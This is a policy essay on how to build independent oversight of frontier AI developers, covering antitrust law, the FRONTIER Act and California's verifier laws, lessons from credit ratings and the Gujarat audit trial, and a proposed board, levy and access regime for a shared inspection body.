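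In a blog post on 13 September, Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepted that AI needs guardrails, but objected to the large companies deciding who writes them. Cohere competes with those companies, so Gomez has an interest in the dispute, as do Zuckerberg and Huang. The objection could still be right, because competitors are often the first to notice a rule that favours someone else.

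### Antitrust limits

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies may usually set technical standards together, but they risk a lawsuit if they use the process to exclude someone. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the leading producer of steel conduit could not claim immunity from antitrust law for packing a standards meeting with its supporters. The standards body may be liable too. In 1982 the Court held an engineering society responsible after its volunteers, including an executive of one manufacturer, helped that manufacturer cast doubt on the safety of a rival's boiler part.

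A coordinated slowdown would be harder to defend than a shared test. If three developers agree to hold back their next models for six months, they are agreeing to limit what they sell, and a good motive might not be a legal defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' ban on competitive bidding, although the engineers argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The justices held that competitors may not decide for themselves that competition is bad for the public.

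In its June blueprint, OpenAI asked for "legal certainty" that developers may share threat information, test methods and lessons from incidents. Thomas thinks Congress should create an antitrust exception for safety coordination. In the meantime, the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which can shield participants from antitrust liability. That would be quicker but would make the body depend on the president, whose defense secretary threatened to use the same law against Anthropic.

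The planned Standards Authority would have no new law or federal supervisor behind it. The accord encourages the companies to meet and set standards, but a president's encouragement doesn't change antitrust law. This administration may be unlikely to sue over meetings it asked for, but a later one could, and state governments and excluded competitors can also sue. The authority would be legally safest if it published the general requirements of its tests, let any developer apply on the same terms, and kept commercial plans away from the founders' staff. It should probably leave decisions about slowdowns to the government.

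### Independent majorities and exemptions

One answer supporters give to the charge that a shared body would protect its founders is an independent majority on its board. Thomas suggests two or three more independent members than industry members, serving long, staggered terms and removable only by the board. Developers would jointly elect the industry members, so no company would own a seat.

On a board with 12 independent and ten industry members, the industry members can win a vote by persuading only two of the independents, if they vote together. Rivalry between the companies will often prevent this, since a rule that helps Google may hurt OpenAI. Thomas relies on the same rivalry for enforcement, arguing that some member will always want a particular standard applied to the others. But all ten industry members may agree on a rule that burdens a newcomer, and outsiders would then depend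 on the independent members alone.

It therefore matters who chooses the independent members. Thomas would require each new one to win majorities among both the industry members and the sitting independents. This would produce people the developers respect, but it would also let the developers block anyone known for being tough. The foreign-proposed members of Ukraine's selection panel had a similar veto, but theirs was easier to justify because the anti-corruption bureau would not be investigating them.

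Funding raises the same difficulty. Thomas proposes a levy on companies that sell computing power, so that no single developer's contribution matters much. But Google is one of the largest of these companies, and two others, Amazon and Microsoft, have invested heavily in Anthropic and OpenAI. Nguyen and colleagues would also have each developer commit to both funding and access in a single multi-year agreement, so that no developer could quietly withdraw either after an unwelcome finding.

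Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities, which would spare small developers the cost of tests they don't need. However, a small company would lose the exemption once it built a model good enough to compete with the body's founders, which is when they would have the most reason to obstruct it. To address this, Thomas would let the government supervisor set the threshold, starting with models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations.

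If the threshold for testing rises as the best models improve, start-ups stay exempt for longer, but a model as dangerous as last year's best may escape testing. If the threshold stays fixed, it will catch more small companies every year as training becomes cheaper. A fixed threshold makes more sense for a danger such as help with biological weapons, which doesn't shrink when another company builds a more capable model. The body could then use larger companies' fees to pay for small developers' tests.

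Supporters can also point out that the rules would bind the founders. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic build many of the most capable models, so they would face the tests first and most often. The tests would burden them, though less than they would burden a start-up. But the rules would do little to constrain the founders if the testers excused their failures. Outsiders would have much more reason to trust the body if it published a serious finding against a founder and that founder delayed a release because of it.

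## Private inspectors licensed by the state, and who should pay them

If one shared body did all the testing, anyone who captured it would influence every report. Some lawmakers and scholars would rather have the state decide how safe AI models must be and license several private inspectors to check the models. These inspectors, which US bills call independent verification organisations, would compete for developers' business. Competition might produce better tests, but if developers choose and pay their own inspectors, it might also reward inspectors for finding fewer problems.

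### Regulatory markets

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls this arrangement a regulatory market. In 2019 she proposed it for AI with Jack Clark, who then worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum crash rate for self-driving cars, and licensed private regulators work out how to achieve it. Companies must buy oversight from one of these regulators, and the government can withdraw the licence of any regulator that does its job badly.

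According to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, supporters of licensed private inspectors argue that legislators understand frontier models less well than developers do, and that rules fixed in advance soon go out of date. A private inspector can also pay its staff more than a government office can, and change its tests without waiting for a new law.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposed a voluntary version in which developers that met a private body's standards would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. Fathom, the non-profit that Freedman runs, turned this into model legislation. In spring 2026 Virginia ordered a study of the idea, and Connecticut authorised a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully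 shielding it.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan took the idea to Congress. Under their June draft, CAISI would have licensed the verifiers, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. They introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it went to committee on July 23. The bill will expire in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

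### The FRONTIER Act and California's two laws

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require a licensed verifier only for "very large" developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. California passed two weaker laws in September 2026. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) creates a voluntary scheme for approving verifiers, and *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) requires AI auditors to register with the state.

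| | FRONTIER Act | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Bill in committee | Law; approval rules due by January 2028 | Law; registration compulsory from January 2029 |
| Who approves inspectors | An under secretary of commerce for AI security | California's Government Operations Agency | The same agency, through a public registry |
| Who needs one | Very large developers | Nobody | Companies that need an AI audit under another state law |
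| Who chooses the inspector | The developer | The developer | The company |
| Who pays | The developer; conflict-of-interest rules still to come | The developer, at market rates that can't depend on the result | The company, at "reasonable" rates |
| What becomes public | A summary and a redacted report, within 30 days | The approval criteria | The auditor's registration details |
| Grounds for losing approval | Misleading plans, lost independence, outdated methods or unsafe models | Conflicts of interest, misrepresentation or poor work | Any violation, after notice and a chance to fix it |

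The federal bill has strong rules on access and reporting. A developer would have to give its verifier unredacted records and let it question staff, and the verifier would report at least every six months. The under secretary and the developer would receive each report at the same time, which would make it hard to suppress. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model.

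But the bill also leaves a great deal to the verifier's judgement. A developer passes if its precautions are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A private firm hired by the developer would therefore help decide how much risk to life is acceptable in exchange for a model's benefits.

A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved proved unsafe, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This is a good rule, but it may take an accident to trigger it. A verifier would also lose its licence if new technology had made its methods obsolete, a ground vague enough for an administration to use against a verifier it disliked. The under secretary would owe the job to the Commerce Secretary, who answers to the president. Victims of a disaster could sue the verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful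 misconduct.

California's scheme used to be more ambitious. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version of the bill would have had the Attorney General approve private bodies for three years at a time, and courts would have presumed that a developer with a certificate had taken reasonable care. Legislators dropped that presumption and, in August, a planned state standards commission. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed the August changes but still called the scheme premature. Developers don't have to use the scheme, though the bill's sponsor announced it as a "landmark law" in the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

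AB 1405 also lost a safeguard in the legislature. An earlier version would have barred auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final law only forbids them to seek or accept a job there during the audit. An auditor can therefore write a lenient report and apply for a job with the developer as soon as the audit ends.

### How competition could reward leniency

AI Frontiers objects that developers who choose their own inspectors have a reason to prefer lenient ones, since a strict inspector would slow them down and might block a product launch. Inspectors know this. Because there are only a handful of developers to serve, losing one client could cost an inspection firm a fifth of its income or more, so even a conscientious inspector may start to give clients the benefit of the doubt. Customers can't easily punish leniency, because until something goes wrong, an inspector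 that misses dangers looks just like one whose clients have safe models.

Letting developers choose their verifier can weaken inspections even if every verifier is honest. Suppose five verifiers each detect 80% of dangerous models, and their mistakes are independent. If a developer could quietly go from one to the next until somebody passed its model, it would be caught only if all five found the danger, so the detection rate would fall from 80% to 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33%. The fall would be smaller if the verifiers tended to miss the same things. The FRONTIER Act makes this harder to do by sending every report to the government, but a developer could still sound out several verifiers before hiring one.

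### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors paid for the ratings until about 1970, when the agencies began charging the issuers of the securities instead. By the 2000s, banks that turned mortgages into securities could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion, and usually paid the full fee only for the ratings they used. In 2004 an employee of Standard & Poor's wrote about a meeting to discuss adjusting the agency's criteria "because of the ongoing threat of losing deals".

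In 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day, and it later downgraded 83% of them. Some of this was error rather than leniency, because the agencies' models badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall nationwide. Many banks made the same mistake with their own money and kept highly rated securities that later ruined them.

Corporate bonds provide cleaner evidence about competition, since their ratings didn't depend on those mortgage models. The economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as Fitch, a third agency, gained market share, the two older agencies issued higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting default.

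Official approval didn't prevent any of this. The SEC had recognised the main agencies since 1975, and banks and pension funds relied on their ratings to comply with other rules. Withdrawing recognition from one of the three would have disrupted the whole market. A government with only two or three licensed AI verifiers would find it similarly hard to revoke a licence.

### The Gujarat pollution-audit trial

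The best evidence on who should pay inspectors comes from factories in India. A court had ordered polluting plants in Gujarat to have yearly environmental audits by private firms, which the plants chose and paid. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

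The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put 233 in a treatment group, and the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors. They randomly assigned an auditor to each plant in the treatment group and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors in the treatment group also earned a bonus for accuracy.

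The old system had produced almost useless reports. Auditors who worked for the plants reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke), when the true figure was 59%. Their readings clustered just below the limit. Even if every violation they reported was real, a clean report lowered the chance that a plant was over the limit only from 59% to 56%.

The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by 80%, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a summary by 3ie, which funded the study. If false reports about particulates fell by that much and pollution stayed the same, a plant with a clean report would have about a 20% chance of being in violation. Some auditors worked under the old and new arrangements at the same time, and they reported more truthfully only under the new one, so their honesty evidently depended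 on who paid them and whether anyone would check their work.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants. On a bell curve, this would move a plant from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile. The change is modest, but the trial altered only the audits, not the pollution limits or the penalties. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks for its own scheme.

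### What may not transfer to AI

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and rechecks together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. A legislature that adopted only central payment might get much less than an 80% improvement.

Pollution is also far easier to recheck than AI safety. A second team can put a probe in the same chimney and compare its reading with a legal limit. Two competent testers may honestly disagree about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the developer may have changed the model between their visits. An accuracy bonus would be hard to calculate without a known correct answer.

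Gujarat's regulator could order a plant to close, so plant managers had reason to worry about an accurate report. The FRONTIER Act would provide some of that pressure, but California's voluntary scheme wouldn't. The trial also had unusual support, as 3ie reports that the regulator, the industry and the auditors all agreed that the existing system wasn't working. AI developers might resist much harder if the state chose the inspectors who would see their most valuable secrets.

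Still, the main lesson probably does carry over, since an auditor's dependence on a client doesn't come from anything peculiar to chimneys.

### A pooled assessment fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that developers pay into a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. The suggested contribution is 0.05% of capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million a year for a leading company. At the top of that range, one company would pay more than three times CAISI's 2026 funding.

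*Outsider Oversight* (2022) also favours a central fund, or a regulator that picks the auditor, and recommends a board to discipline auditors who break the rules. According to Fathom, Anthropic supports pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators, while OpenAI would let developers hire their own auditors. Fathom, which itself advocates licensed verifiers, calls OpenAI's version the weakest.

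If a fund pays inspectors, they don't have to worry about offending one client, but an inspector that offended the fund's managers could lose all of its work at once. Koivula and Tlaie propose that an independent non-profit run the fund, but that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' joint safety group, bring together the founders and provide the first money. Developers could also stop paying unless a law made contributions compulsory, like the levy that funds the PCAOB.

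### Random assignment with few inspectors

A lottery would stop developers from choosing lenient inspectors, but it needs enough inspectors to draw from. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), states that no healthy market of verifiers exists today. To allow for this shortage, the FRONTIER Act would not require developers to hire a verifier until at least a year after the under secretary first licensed one that could take on a client. If none qualified, no developer would need an inspection.

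Conflicts of interest would further shrink the pool of eligible inspectors. Brundage and colleagues recommend public registers of auditors' interests, waiting periods between jobs and limits on selling other services to the same client. But they warn that excluding every expert with ties to the developers might leave too few people to do the work. If only three firms were qualified and one had just hired a developer's former safety chief, the lottery to inspect that developer would choose between the other two, and the developer could cultivate both.

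ARI would eventually have two verifiers examine each type of risk, one chosen by the developer and the other by the government. A large difference between their findings would lead to a review. This is a clever way to expose a lenient inspector, but it doubles the demand for inspectors. ARI would also limit the share of a verifier's income that could come from one developer. If a verifier worked only for five developers, at least one would supply 20% or more of its income, so a limit below 20% would force it to find other business.

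### Insurance that puts capital at risk

AI Frontiers would instead make developers buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a danger has to pay the claims, so it has a reason to hire strict inspectors and charge careless developers more. Inspectors may gain clients for years by being lenient, but an insurer that did this would attract the developers most likely to bankrupt it.

Relying on insurers works best for harms that happen fairly often, because insurers can learn from past claims. Koivula and Tlaie trace Germany's TÜV inspection bodies to a boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865, after which more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn which precautions worked, and one explosion didn't damage boilers across the country, whereas a flaw in a widely used AI model could cause losses in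 many places at once.

An insurer also can't lose more than it has. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a model will cause $1 trillion of damage, and its insurer has $10 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected loss is at most $10 million, so it would have only 1% of the incentive it should have to prevent the disaster. The government could cover larger losses, but taxpayers would then bear most of the risk.

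Insurance also depends on courts holding developers liable. Ball's proposal would reduce that liability to persuade developers to join, so an insurer would be less careful about the harms that the liability covers.

### Government examination as a backstop

ARI would start with government examiners and add private verifiers only where an official had certified that there were enough of them. The government would always do some of the examinations, inspect the verifiers' work and decide for itself whether a developer's safety plan was adequate. Verifiers would lose any protection from lawsuits once the public depended on their findings, whereas the FRONTIER Act provides broad immunity.

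This plan doesn't depend on a market that may never develop, but it does rely on a government that has struggled to recruit testers. ARI concedes that officials probably couldn't examine every developer continuously. The plan would also give more work to agencies whose heads the president can dismiss, and a private verifier that contradicted a politically motivated finding would risk its licence.

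Rechecking would need fewer government staff than examining everything. The rechecks in Gujarat covered only a sample of readings, and auditors didn't know in advance which ones. An office about the size of CAISI could repeat a few of each verifier's tests, chosen at random.

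## What the cases have in common, and a design for a shared body

A body that oversees several rival AI developers would need protection against many different failures. The table compares eleven existing bodies.

| Body | Who appoints and removes its leaders | Money | Staff | Publication | Power to act | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAC, Hong Kong | Beijing, on the Chief Executive's nomination; no fixed term | Government budget | Contracts; internal checks | Yearly reports | Arrests; the Secretary for Justice prosecutes | Amnesty after the 1977 police revolt |
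| KPK, Indonesia | Parliament, from the president's shortlist | Government budget | Civil servants since 2021 | Regular reports | Investigates and prosecutes | Purge through a civics test |
| NABU, Ukraine | Cabinet, from a panel's three finalists; one seven-year term | Government budget | Checks on wealth; appeal to a court | Six-monthly reports; outside audit | Investigates; SAPO prosecutes | Lost its independence for nine days |
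| FINRA | Board picks public governors; firms elect most industry ones | Compulsory fees | Private employees | Penalties | Fines and expulsion | Ignored warnings about Stanford |
| PCAOB | SEC, at will | Compulsory levy | Exactly two accountants on a board of five | Partial inspection reports | Fines and bans | Leak to KPMG |
| FAA | President and Senate | Mainly ticket and fuel taxes | Boeing employs many of its certifiers | Safety orders | Can ground aircraft | Approved the 737 MAX |
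| NRC | President and Senate | Mostly licence fees | Resident inspectors leave after seven years | Inspection findings | Can close plants | Delayed the Davis-Besse inspection |
| INPO | Member companies | Members' dues | Borrows members' engineers | No ratings | Peer pressure; insurance premiums | Could not change Peach Bottom alone |
| CAISI | Commerce Department, at will | Yearly budget | Federal ethics rules | Reportedly paused in June 2026 | None | Lost two directors in four months |
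| UK AI Security Institute | Government department | Department's budget | Civil service rules, higher pay | Research and some test results | None | Lost access to a model after a US request |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | EU budget | EU staff rules | No general duty | Fines, access orders, recalls | None yet, but fines could provoke tariffs |

### Patterns and exceptions

The damage usually came through whatever the rules protected least. Indonesia's politicians changed the KPK's staff contracts. Ukraine's parliament left NABU's director in office but gave another official control of the cases. US officials reportedly stopped CAISI's reports while its tests continued. They also reportedly interrupted the UK institute's access to a model, though they had no authority over the institute. Protecting the head of an oversight body therefore does little good if its staff, cases, access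 or reports are exposed. The PCAOB is an exception because the House voted to abolish it, and no internal rule can prevent that.

Industry money is less dangerous when companies can't stop paying it. Brokers can't withhold FINRA's fees, whereas banks could leave a rating agency for one that gave higher ratings. But the SEC could still cut the PCAOB's compulsory levy, so a law would have to set the amount as well as the duty to pay.

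Findings also need consequences. INPO couldn't get Peach Bottom's owners to act until the NRC closed the plant. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, has said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). But power isn't enough without technical understanding. The FAA could have refused to certify the 737 MAX but didn't understand its software. The UK institute has no power over developers but has still found faults they had missed.

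Singapore fits these patterns worst. Its anti-corruption bureau sits in the Prime Minister's Office, yet Singapore scored better than Hong Kong. A leader who wants an honest inspectorate can evidently have one without much insulation, but the next leader may not want one.

Most of these cases are famous because something went very well or very badly. Only the Gujarat and Brazilian studies used random assignment, so the other cases are better evidence of how an oversight body can fail than of how often such failures occur.

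### The Council on Foreign Relations plan

Nguyen and colleagues, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, list five questions that the plans for a FINRA-style body left open:

1. Independence: how can companies pay for the body without influencing it?
2. National security: how can it protect findings that would help an enemy without becoming part of the intelligence services?
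3. Legitimacy: why would foreign governments, or people worried about jobs and privacy, accept a body that American companies fund?
4. Access and talent: can it see what it needs to see, and hire people who understand it?
5. Measurement: how much confidence do today's tests deserve, when models soon outgrow them and testers often don't report the margin of error?

The proposed design separates three jobs. People with no industry funding would write the specifications, which define "safe" and "tested". Developers would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that runs AI benchmarks. Public-interest institutions would do the evaluations. For example, RAND, which has long experience of classified research, could work with the Center for Democracy & Technology. A small group of intelligence officials would tell the testers about threats but not write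 the tests.

The 2001 reform of international accounting standards supports the first separation, but neutral funding would not have stopped the makers of steel conduit from packing a vote. Neutral funding is also hard to find. Governments buy AI from the developers, and some philanthropists who pay for AI safety research have invested in those companies. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has funded AI safety research and led an early funding round for Anthropic in 2021.

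Developers could safely help build software that runs tests and records the results, but they shouldn't help write the test questions. That would let them know in advance what would be tested, the same advantage KPMG got from the PCAOB's inspection lists.

Splitting the work among three organisations may also scatter knowledge, as happened with MCAS at the FAA, so one of them would have to receive all the information.

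Tying each developer's funding to access, as Nguyen and colleagues also suggest, doesn't help with a developer that refuses to sign at all.

### A board of nine with three appointers

A shared body could have a board of nine members serving single six-year terms, with three seats falling vacant every two years. Three appointers would each fill one of those seats. They could be the national science academies of several countries acting jointly, a group of governments with their own AI testing institutes, and a council of organisations that depend on safe AI, such as hospitals, power companies and consumer groups.

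| Who fills the seats | Seats after two rounds | Seats after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A sole appointer | 6 | 9 |
| Two allied appointers out of three | 4 | 6 |
| One of three equal appointers | 2 | 3 |

A four-year presidential term includes two rounds of vacancies, so a president who filled every vacancy would choose six of the nine members, a majority. As one of three equal appointers, the president would choose only two. Even two appointers working together would choose only four members in that time, one short of a majority.

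These figures assume that members serve out their terms. A sole appointer who could fire members at will could replace all nine in a day. The board should therefore be able to remove a member only for misconduct, an undisclosed interest or inability to do the job, and only if six of the other eight members vote for it. If a member left early, whoever appointed them would choose a replacement for the rest of the term. If an appointer left a seat empty for 90 days, the other two would fill it together, so no appointer could paralyse the board by refusing to appoint.

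Developers would have no seats on the board, though they could comment publicly on draft tests. Without seats, they may resist paying for the board, and it would lose some expertise. An incompetent member might stay for years, and voters couldn't remove any member.

The US Constitution also allows only the president, the courts or the heads of departments to appoint officials who exercise significant federal power. A board with outside appointers could examine developers and publish its findings, but only a government could impose fines or block a release.

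### A fixed levy and a right of access

A law should set each developer's levy by a formula that stays the same for six years, so that nobody can cut it after an unwelcome report. IFP put the cost of a fully equipped CAISI at $84 million a year, which five developers could cover by paying an average of $20 million each. Start-ups would pay in proportion to their revenue. The body should save any surplus rather than refund it the way FINRA does. The levy might be too small if the number of models grew quickly, so the formula should account for that number.

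Developers should owe the levy regardless of what the body decides about them. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a National AI Charter Authority that would license smaller AI companies and be funded by charter fees, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Such an authority could lose income by refusing a charter.

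Inspectors need the same access as a developer's own risk staff, including access to models the company uses only internally. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) note in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that outside checks largely miss the dangers of using a model internally before its release.

Anthropic has shown that access of this kind is practical. In October 2026 it gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. It withheld customer data, legally privileged information and details of its models' architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators' practice of stationing examiners inside large banks. Unlike those banks,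 however, Anthropic chose who would examine it.

Inspectors should also examine each company's security and governance. Gomez and colleagues argue that findings about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest and cost the most to produce. Findings about security systems last longer, and those about governance, such as who can override a decision to delay a release, last longest. The body could test every new frontier model and review each company's security and governance once a year.

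The number of reviews should be manageable. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. If five developers each released models at that rate, the body would have about 17 reviews a year. If each review took 30 days, one or two would usually be in progress at once. Faster releases would raise that number, and several developers might well release models at about the same time.

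OpenAI's blueprint automatically permits a release if the oversight body misses its deadline. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead. A single extension of 15 days would give an overworked body time to finish without letting it hold up a company indefinitely, though the developer would lose two weeks through no fault of its own.

### Vetting, waiting periods and separate teams

A panel of three people, none chosen by the chief executive, should vet the staff. It could dismiss someone only for reasons on a published list, such as hiding a financial interest, leaking, lying to the panel or posing a security risk supported by evidence. It could not ask about employees' politics or whether they expect AI to cause a catastrophe. The employee would get written reasons and an independent appeal, which would have made the KPK's civics test much harder to use for purging staff. If the evidence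 was secret, a panel member with a security clearance would have to examine it within 30 days while the employee stayed on full pay.

The body would have to keep some employees with strong opinions about a particular developer. It could limit the effect of those opinions by having a second tester check important judgements. Financial interests are easier to deal with. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts that evaluators should not hold shares in a company they evaluate. In a shared body, the rule should cover shares in all the developers, since a tester who held shares in one could also profit by failing its competitor.

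Technical staff should wait a year before joining a developer. The evidence that officials go easy on future employers is mixed, but the KPMG case is a good reason to worry about the information they take with them. A developer that released a model every 110 days would release about three in that year, and much of what a departing tester knew would be out of date. Few people would accept the wait without pay. If 15 people a year left for developers, paying each the $195,200 salary that IFP assumed would cost about $2.9 million, or 3% of a $100 million budget.

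A separate team should handle each developer's secrets, so that anyone who leaves knows only one company's secrets, not those of all five. This would leave some teams idle while others were overloaded, and testers might not notice that two companies' models had the same fault. A small central group could give every team the same tests to run and compare the scores without learning how any of the models worked.

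### Reports, comparisons and appeals

Within 30 days of finishing a review, the body should publish a summary of what it tested, what access it had, what it found and how the developer responded. It could withhold details only if they would help an attacker, expose private data or reveal a genuine trade secret. Each redaction would need a written reason and would expire after six months unless an independent adjudicator renewed it.

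Khan recommends giving a regulator the full text of developers' safety reports so that it can check the redactions. The shared body should get the full text too, although this creates another copy that could be stolen.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, also calls for time limits on the redaction process. It asks for direct access to company boards, protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering report. Many of the signatories work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they would benefit from these terms. But the terms would also bar evaluators from accepting payment that depends on their findings and from doing other significant business with the developers.

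Before making an adverse finding, the central group should run the same test on every comparable model. In an emergency, the body could issue a provisional warning and finish the comparison within a week. It should also publish, for each developer, how long reviews took and how many extra tests it requested. With only five companies, some differences would be due to chance, but a large difference would require an explanation.

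A developer could appeal to three experts who had taken no part in the decision, and they would have to answer within 14 days. Since no developer will appeal against a lenient finding, the same experts should re-examine a random sample of clean reports. Hong Kong's citizen committee does something similar when it reviews cases that the ICAC wants to drop. The main drawback is that this would occupy more of the few people qualified to test models.

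### A hostile government

Appointments would be a slow way for a president to control the body. It would be easier to pressure the companies or replace the head of the agency that acts on the body's findings.

The president could also revoke inspectors' security clearances. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 1988, US courts have generally refused to review the merits of such decisions. As few staff as possible should therefore need a clearance, and the body should be able to complete and publish its unclassified work without those who do.

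The design fails if the president asks developers to keep the inspectors out and the developers agree. They might well agree, because the president can hurt them in many other ways. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, note that informal negotiations ended the June restrictions on both Anthropic and OpenAI. They cite two legal scholars who consider this kind of "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary law. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create a new expert agency, but the president could probably fire its head.

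### A united industry

Developers couldn't cut a compulsory levy or vote out the board, but they could still lobby legislators whenever the levy formula came up for renewal. Inspectors hired from the industry may also share its view of which dangers matter.

Using several evaluators helps less against a united industry than against one company. Suppose two evaluators each detect 80% of dangerous models when honest, but each has a 20% chance of being captured. One evaluator alone would catch 64% of dangerous models. If the two fail independently, together they would catch 87%. If the industry always captures both or neither, they would catch only 77%.

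A voluntary body would have little defence if its members demanded easier tests and threatened to leave together, because their departure would leave it with no income and nothing to inspect.

### One developer against a rival

Under this design, no developer could vote on a rival's model or lend engineers to examine it. If a competitor sent in a tip about a model, the body would test all comparable models. This would have been a better response to Amazon's warning about Fable 5, especially since Amazon invests in Anthropic and also develops its own models.

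A developer could still try to influence the tests, for example by using the public comment period to argue for a requirement that its own model already meets and a rival's does not. Khan warns that neutral laws can become "an industry regime" if the industry shapes the measurements, and wants public methods, independent validation and a public body with the final say.

The central group could try each proposed test on existing models before adopting it, to see which companies it would hurt. But even a good test may hurt one company more than the others, so the board would have to use its judgement, and that company may never accept that the board was fair.

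### A leak by departing staff

The waiting period and separate teams would limit how much a departing employee's knowledge could help a developer. The body should also write many more test questions than it needs, choose among them at random for each review and show each employee only some of them. This would give it a check on developers that the PCAOB did not have on KPMG. If a developer's next model did much better on questions that a former employee had seen than on equally hard ones the employee had not seen, the body would have good reason to suspect a leak.

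This method can't detect the theft of an idea, such as a cheaper way to train a model. Withholding details of a model's architecture, as Anthropic does with METR, reduces that danger but may also hide something inspectors need to know. The waiting period also wouldn't deter a foreign spy. Nguyen and colleagues expect the body to become one of the world's most valuable targets for espionage.

### What contracts, US law and an international agreement could supply

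Developers could adopt much of the design by contract. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the White House accord specifies neither a common auditor nor a single testing method. The six signatories could still use their meetings on standards to agree on common rules for access, publication deadlines, conflicts of interest and appeals.

Anthropic already lets METR publish without its approval and publicly dispute redactions. But SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, still needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

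Contracts can't bind a developer that won't sign, and they would be a poor substitute for a law on waiting periods. California, where several of the developers are based, voids most contracts that prevent people from taking a new job. Developers could agree not to hire recent inspectors, but no-hire agreements between competitors can break antitrust law.

Congress could make the levy, access, deadlines and waiting period compulsory. Democrats take control in January and may get some Republican support, but President Trump has resisted anything that might hold back the industry, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

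On 30 November Dario Amodei published an outline for legislation that includes embedded evaluators, independent tests and government power to block unsafe models. It also suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Inspectors could enforce that wait only if they had access to internal models.

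Khan also warns Congress against overriding state AI laws before the federal replacement works. The new law could leave state rules in force until the shared body had completed its first full year of reviews.

An international agreement could be another way to demand access. The EU can already fine developers that refuse an evaluation. On 10 November 2026 Australia announced a regulator that would require frontier developers to allow independent evaluations and report incidents quickly, with "significant penalties" for breaking the rules. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the government has not published a draft law or a starting date.

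Governments could agree to accept the shared body's reports and to require any developer selling in their markets to admit its inspectors. The general idea has some support, since 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI in September, according to Stan. A developer that excluded inspectors at the president's request would risk losing customers across several large economies. But foreign governments would have no sales to block if the US government kept the model inside the country.
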